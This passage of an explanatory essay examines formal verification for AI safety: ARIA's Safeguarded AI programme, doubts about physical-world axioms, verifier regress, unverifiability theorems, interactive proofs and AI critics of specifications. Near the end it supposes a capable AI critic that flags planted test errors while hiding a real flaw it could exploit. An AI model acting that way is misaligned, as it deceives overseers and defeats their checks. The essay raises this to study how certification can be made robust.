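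In late 2025, ARIA moved £18 million of the programme's funding from training specialised AI models to general tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

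The applications of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now focus on cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight such projects, with aims from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further call, which offers £2.5–3.5 million per team for security products that AI will verify and a separate team will try to break into.

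This combination of proof and attack has a precedent. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a manned helicopter. An attack can reveal a false assumption that a proof checker would miss.

ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing projects will run to completion. It attributes the decision to the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to any failure in modelling the physical world. The programme will now produce less evidence about domain axioms, such as a figure for braking performance, which are the hardest axioms to certify.

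Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit carefully. But the programme's goals also include handling models and proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's. A certifier can judge one line about friction, however clever the designer, but would need help to judge a million lines about supply chains. The size and clarity of the axioms may therefore matter more to the certifier than the intelligence of the system.

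### Can anyone write axioms for the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal models cannot do all that plans like Tegmark and Omohundro's require. He pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. For example, to prove that a new piece of DNA is harmless, one would need a model of everything it might do in a human body.

Omohundro replied that physicists do know the fundamental laws that govern ordinary human experience. Engineers also have precise, experimentally tested models of fluids, materials and circuits. But knowing the laws is not enough to predict what will happen. Nobody can calculate from particle physics alone how water freezes under high pressure, so scientists rely on approximations fitted to measurements. Even with a perfect calculation, a robot would need facts that the laws of physics don't supply, such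 as whether somebody has just mopped the floor.

Omohundro's other, stronger reply is that people don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems whose safety is easy to prove. His aim was also narrower than some critics thought. He wanted to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure against a defined class of attackers, not to prove that a brain-like AI will always behave well. For example, the designers of a chip that must keep a key secret can choose simple parts, leave generous margins, and add a sensor that erases the key if anybody opens the case. Their model will still be imperfect, like the models engineers use for bridges.

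This works less well when the harm happens outside the designed system. A program can meet a complete specification of its own behaviour and still send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. A proof that rules this out would need a model of that database.

DNA synthesis has the same problem. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety. Engineers might well prove that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on it. The proof is useful, but Dickson's objection still applies to the choice of sequences.

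### Who verifies the verifier?

Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that every verifier can make mistakes, whether it is a person, a program or the whole mathematical community, so each verifier needs another to check it. The chain usually ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify. A program that verifies itself doesn't solve this problem either, because a bug might make it report that it has no bugs. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can make it more likely that a proof is correct, but never certain.

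This matters little in practice for proofs, because separately written checkers are unlikely to accept the same faulty proof, and the person at the end of the chain can read a 300-line checker.

Extra proof checkers don't help test the braking axiom, because they would all accept it even if a wet floor made it false. A braking test checks the axiom by measuring the robot's actual stopping distance. The tape measure might be wrong too, but it is easy to check against a second one, and at some point the measurement is good enough for the warehouse. Since every check could itself be checked, certainty is impossible, but certification only requires enough evidence for a stated use.

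### The claim that no supervisor can certify a general system

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, goes further and argues that even an endless tower of AI supervisors could not certify a general AI system. The main steps are:

1. By Rice's theorem of 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.
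2. For certain kinds of self-modification, it follows that no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety status.
3. An adequate supervisor of a general system must itself be general, so the same limit applies to it.
4. Another supervisor above it would have the same problem, so the top of the tower is never certified.

A robot controller can show why Rice's theorem holds. For any computation, we can build a controller that runs one step of it every second while driving the robot safely, but drives the robot into a wall if the computation ever halts. This controller is safe exactly when the computation never halts. An algorithm that could determine whether any given controller is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

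A certifier can refuse to approve a controller until somebody proves that it is safe. The certifier then doesn't have to judge every controller, but will sometimes reject a safe design.

Other controllers are easy to judge. Suppose every command to the motors passes through a limiter, one line of code that replaces any speed above 2 m/s with 2 m/s. The motors then never receive a command above 2 m/s, however complicated the rest of the program is. Somebody who reads that line and checks that nothing bypasses it has verified the speed limit for infinitely many inputs.

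The limiter reveals two weak points in Gumbau Mezquita's argument. The first is the claim that a practical verifier can inspect a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita proves that some system will behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. For example, suppose testers try inputs 0 to 100 this month and 0 to 101 next month. The system could fail on input 101 this month and on 102 next month, and still pass every test. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a verifier that reads the code or checks a proof isn't limited to sampled behaviour.

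The other weak point is step 3. A 300-line checker can check proofs about programs far more complex than itself. It doesn't need to have their abilities or rewrite itself, so the tower can end with a fixed program that people have read.

Self-modification doesn't change this if the system can't alter the limiter. The system can keep rewriting everything else and changing its behaviour, but it will never command more than 2 m/s. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can avoid the theorem by restricting which changes a system may make, but counts this as a loss of generality. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that an exhaustive search can certify any one fixed, finite system, although the search may take impossibly long.

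So the theorems rule out a procedure that correctly judges every system, but they allow people to certify a system designed to be checked. One of the paper's practical warnings still applies to such systems. If a robot gets new software on Monday and the certifiers finish checking it on Friday, the robot runs uncertified for four days unless somebody switches it off.

### Questioning a stronger prover

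Computer scientists have developed interactive proofs for cases where a full proof is too long to read or nobody can write one down. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover will very probably fail to convince it of a false one.

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, gives a textbook example. The verifier is colour-blind and holds two wallets. The prover claims that one is red and the other green, and says which hand holds which. A round then goes like this:

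1. The verifier puts both wallets behind her back and tosses a coin.
2. If it lands heads, she swaps the wallets. If it lands tails, she doesn't.
3. She shows the wallets again and asks which hand holds the red one.

A prover who sees two colours will always answer correctly. If the wallets look identical to him, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly in all k rounds is 1/2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty. Enough correct answers therefore convince the verifier, who never sees the colours, that the prover can tell the wallets apart.

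That figure is the probability that a false claim passes, not the probability that a claim that passed is false. If a million guessers and one honest prover each took ten rounds, about 977 guessers would pass along with the honest prover. After thirty rounds, probably none of the guessers would.

The protocol also relies on assumptions that extra rounds can't test. The coin tosses must stay secret, and the wallets must differ only in colour. If one wallet has a scratch, a colour-blind prover can pass every round. The verifier learns that the prover can tell the wallets apart, but must assume, as a domain axiom, that the prover does so by colour.

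### A robot's axioms as prime numbers

Carlson wants to use interactive proofs to check the behaviour of AI systems that are more capable than people. One proposal gives each axiom and rule in a control system its own prime number, and gives each behaviour the product of the primes for the axioms and rules the system used to derive it.

Carlson illustrates this with a cartoon robot. "Fallback", which tries options in order, is 2. "Sequence", which carries out steps in order, is 3, and the question "Is task ethical?" is 31. The robot reaches that question through one fallback and two sequences, so the number for this path is

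2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558

The number 558 is divisible by 31, so a verifier can tell at once that the path includes the ethics question. A path numbered 2 × 3 × 37 = 222 doesn't include it. The verifier could pick behaviours at random and ask the prover to show how each one follows from the axioms.

Assigning a prime number to each axiom could help people trace which behaviours depend on it. If the braking axiom had the prime 47 and turned out to be false, engineers could look for every behaviour whose number is divisible by 47. But the numbers would not show whether the axiom was true, because they would be the same on wet and dry floors. Likewise, divisibility by 31 shows that the robot checked whether the task was ethical, but not whether it got the right answer. Carlson admits that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely in general.

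Multiplication also loses the order of the steps, as Carlson notes. "Brake, then turn" and "turn, then brake" would have the same number, although only one of them may avoid a collision. Checking the order would require a different encoding.

### One prover and many human judgements

Most interactive proofs apply only to computations with an exact mathematical description. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study computations that also consult an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the verifier can't see. The oracle could be a database or human judgement. Their example is a long legal contract written by AI, which is correct only if a person would approve every passage. Having someone read the whole contract carefully would cost too much.

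An earlier proposal was to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Chen and colleagues object that this assumes the systems have equal abilities and that one is truthful. They use a single prover instead, but a single prover can't work for every computation. If one wrong answer from the oracle could change the result, the verifier would have to check every answer.

They therefore consider computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 human judgements and would stay the same if up to 1 per cent of them were wrong. The prover reports all 10,000, and the verifier asks people 500 of the questions, chosen at random.

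- If more than 1 per cent of the reports are false, the sample will include at least one false report with a probability of over 99 per cent.
- If 1 per cent or fewer are false, the result is right anyway.

The verifier also needs an interactive proof to check that the prover calculated the result correctly from the reports. This gets harder if some questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover might change its reports along the way. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover commit to checksums of its reports at the start.

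Another protocol needs only one query to the oracle, but the oracle must have a strict algebraic structure. Engineers can give a database that structure, but nobody has shown that human judgement has it.

These protocols take the oracle's answers as given, so the spot checks test whether the prover's reports match what people say, not whether what people say is true. If the people asked about the robot's brakes have seen it only on dry floors, they may all approve 4 m/s², and the protocol will pass on their mistake.

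Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps if people make different mistakes, but not if most of them make the same one. In the flag game experiment, people who judged faulty specifications were wrong more often than right, so a majority vote could easily have made the results worse.

Two of the four protocols also protect only against provers with limited computing power. If the prover is far more capable than its certifiers, the certifiers need some reason to believe that its computing power is within that limit.

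### When does AI criticism count as evidence?

AI can also help people with the axioms. Ammann hopes for tools that help people state what they want and that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The value of this help depends on what people have to trust to use it.

| What the AI provides | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|
| A proof | The checker and the axioms |
| A case that meets the specification but causes harm | Their own judgement of the case |
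| An idea for a physical test | The instruments and the people who run the test |
| A report that it found no problem | The AI's ability and honesty |

A counterexample is useful whatever its source. If an AI system points out that the specification allows the robot to stop right in front of a cyclist, people can see the problem for themselves, even if the same system designed the robot or is more intelligent than they are.

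An AI critic's report of no problems is evidence that an axiom is true only if the critic would probably have objected to a false one. Certifiers can test this by planting errors. Suppose that a critic finds 18 of 20 planted false axioms and wrongly objects to 15 per cent of the true ones. If a new axiom has a 20 per cent chance of being false and the critic doesn't object, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. If a second critic with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently and doesn't object either, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. If the second critic is a copy that makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at about 3 per cent.

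Critics that are kept apart can still share the same errors. Carlson suggests questioning several AI systems that can't communicate, since inconsistent answers would expose a lie. One version of the plan uses identical systems that start under different conditions. They couldn't coordinate their answers during questioning, but they could all have learned the same false belief about floors. Critics from different developers are probably better, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

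Testing with planted errors can also make a critic seem more honest than it is. A capable critic with its own aims might report every planted error but not mention a real one it could exploit. Ammann lists as open questions how much the programme's use of AI depends on those systems being aligned and reliable, and whether people will still be able to steer the most advanced models through 2030.

People can rely less on the critic's honesty if they ask it for tests instead of opinions. If it suggests testing a hard stop on a freshly mopped floor, they can run the test and measure how far the robot slides.
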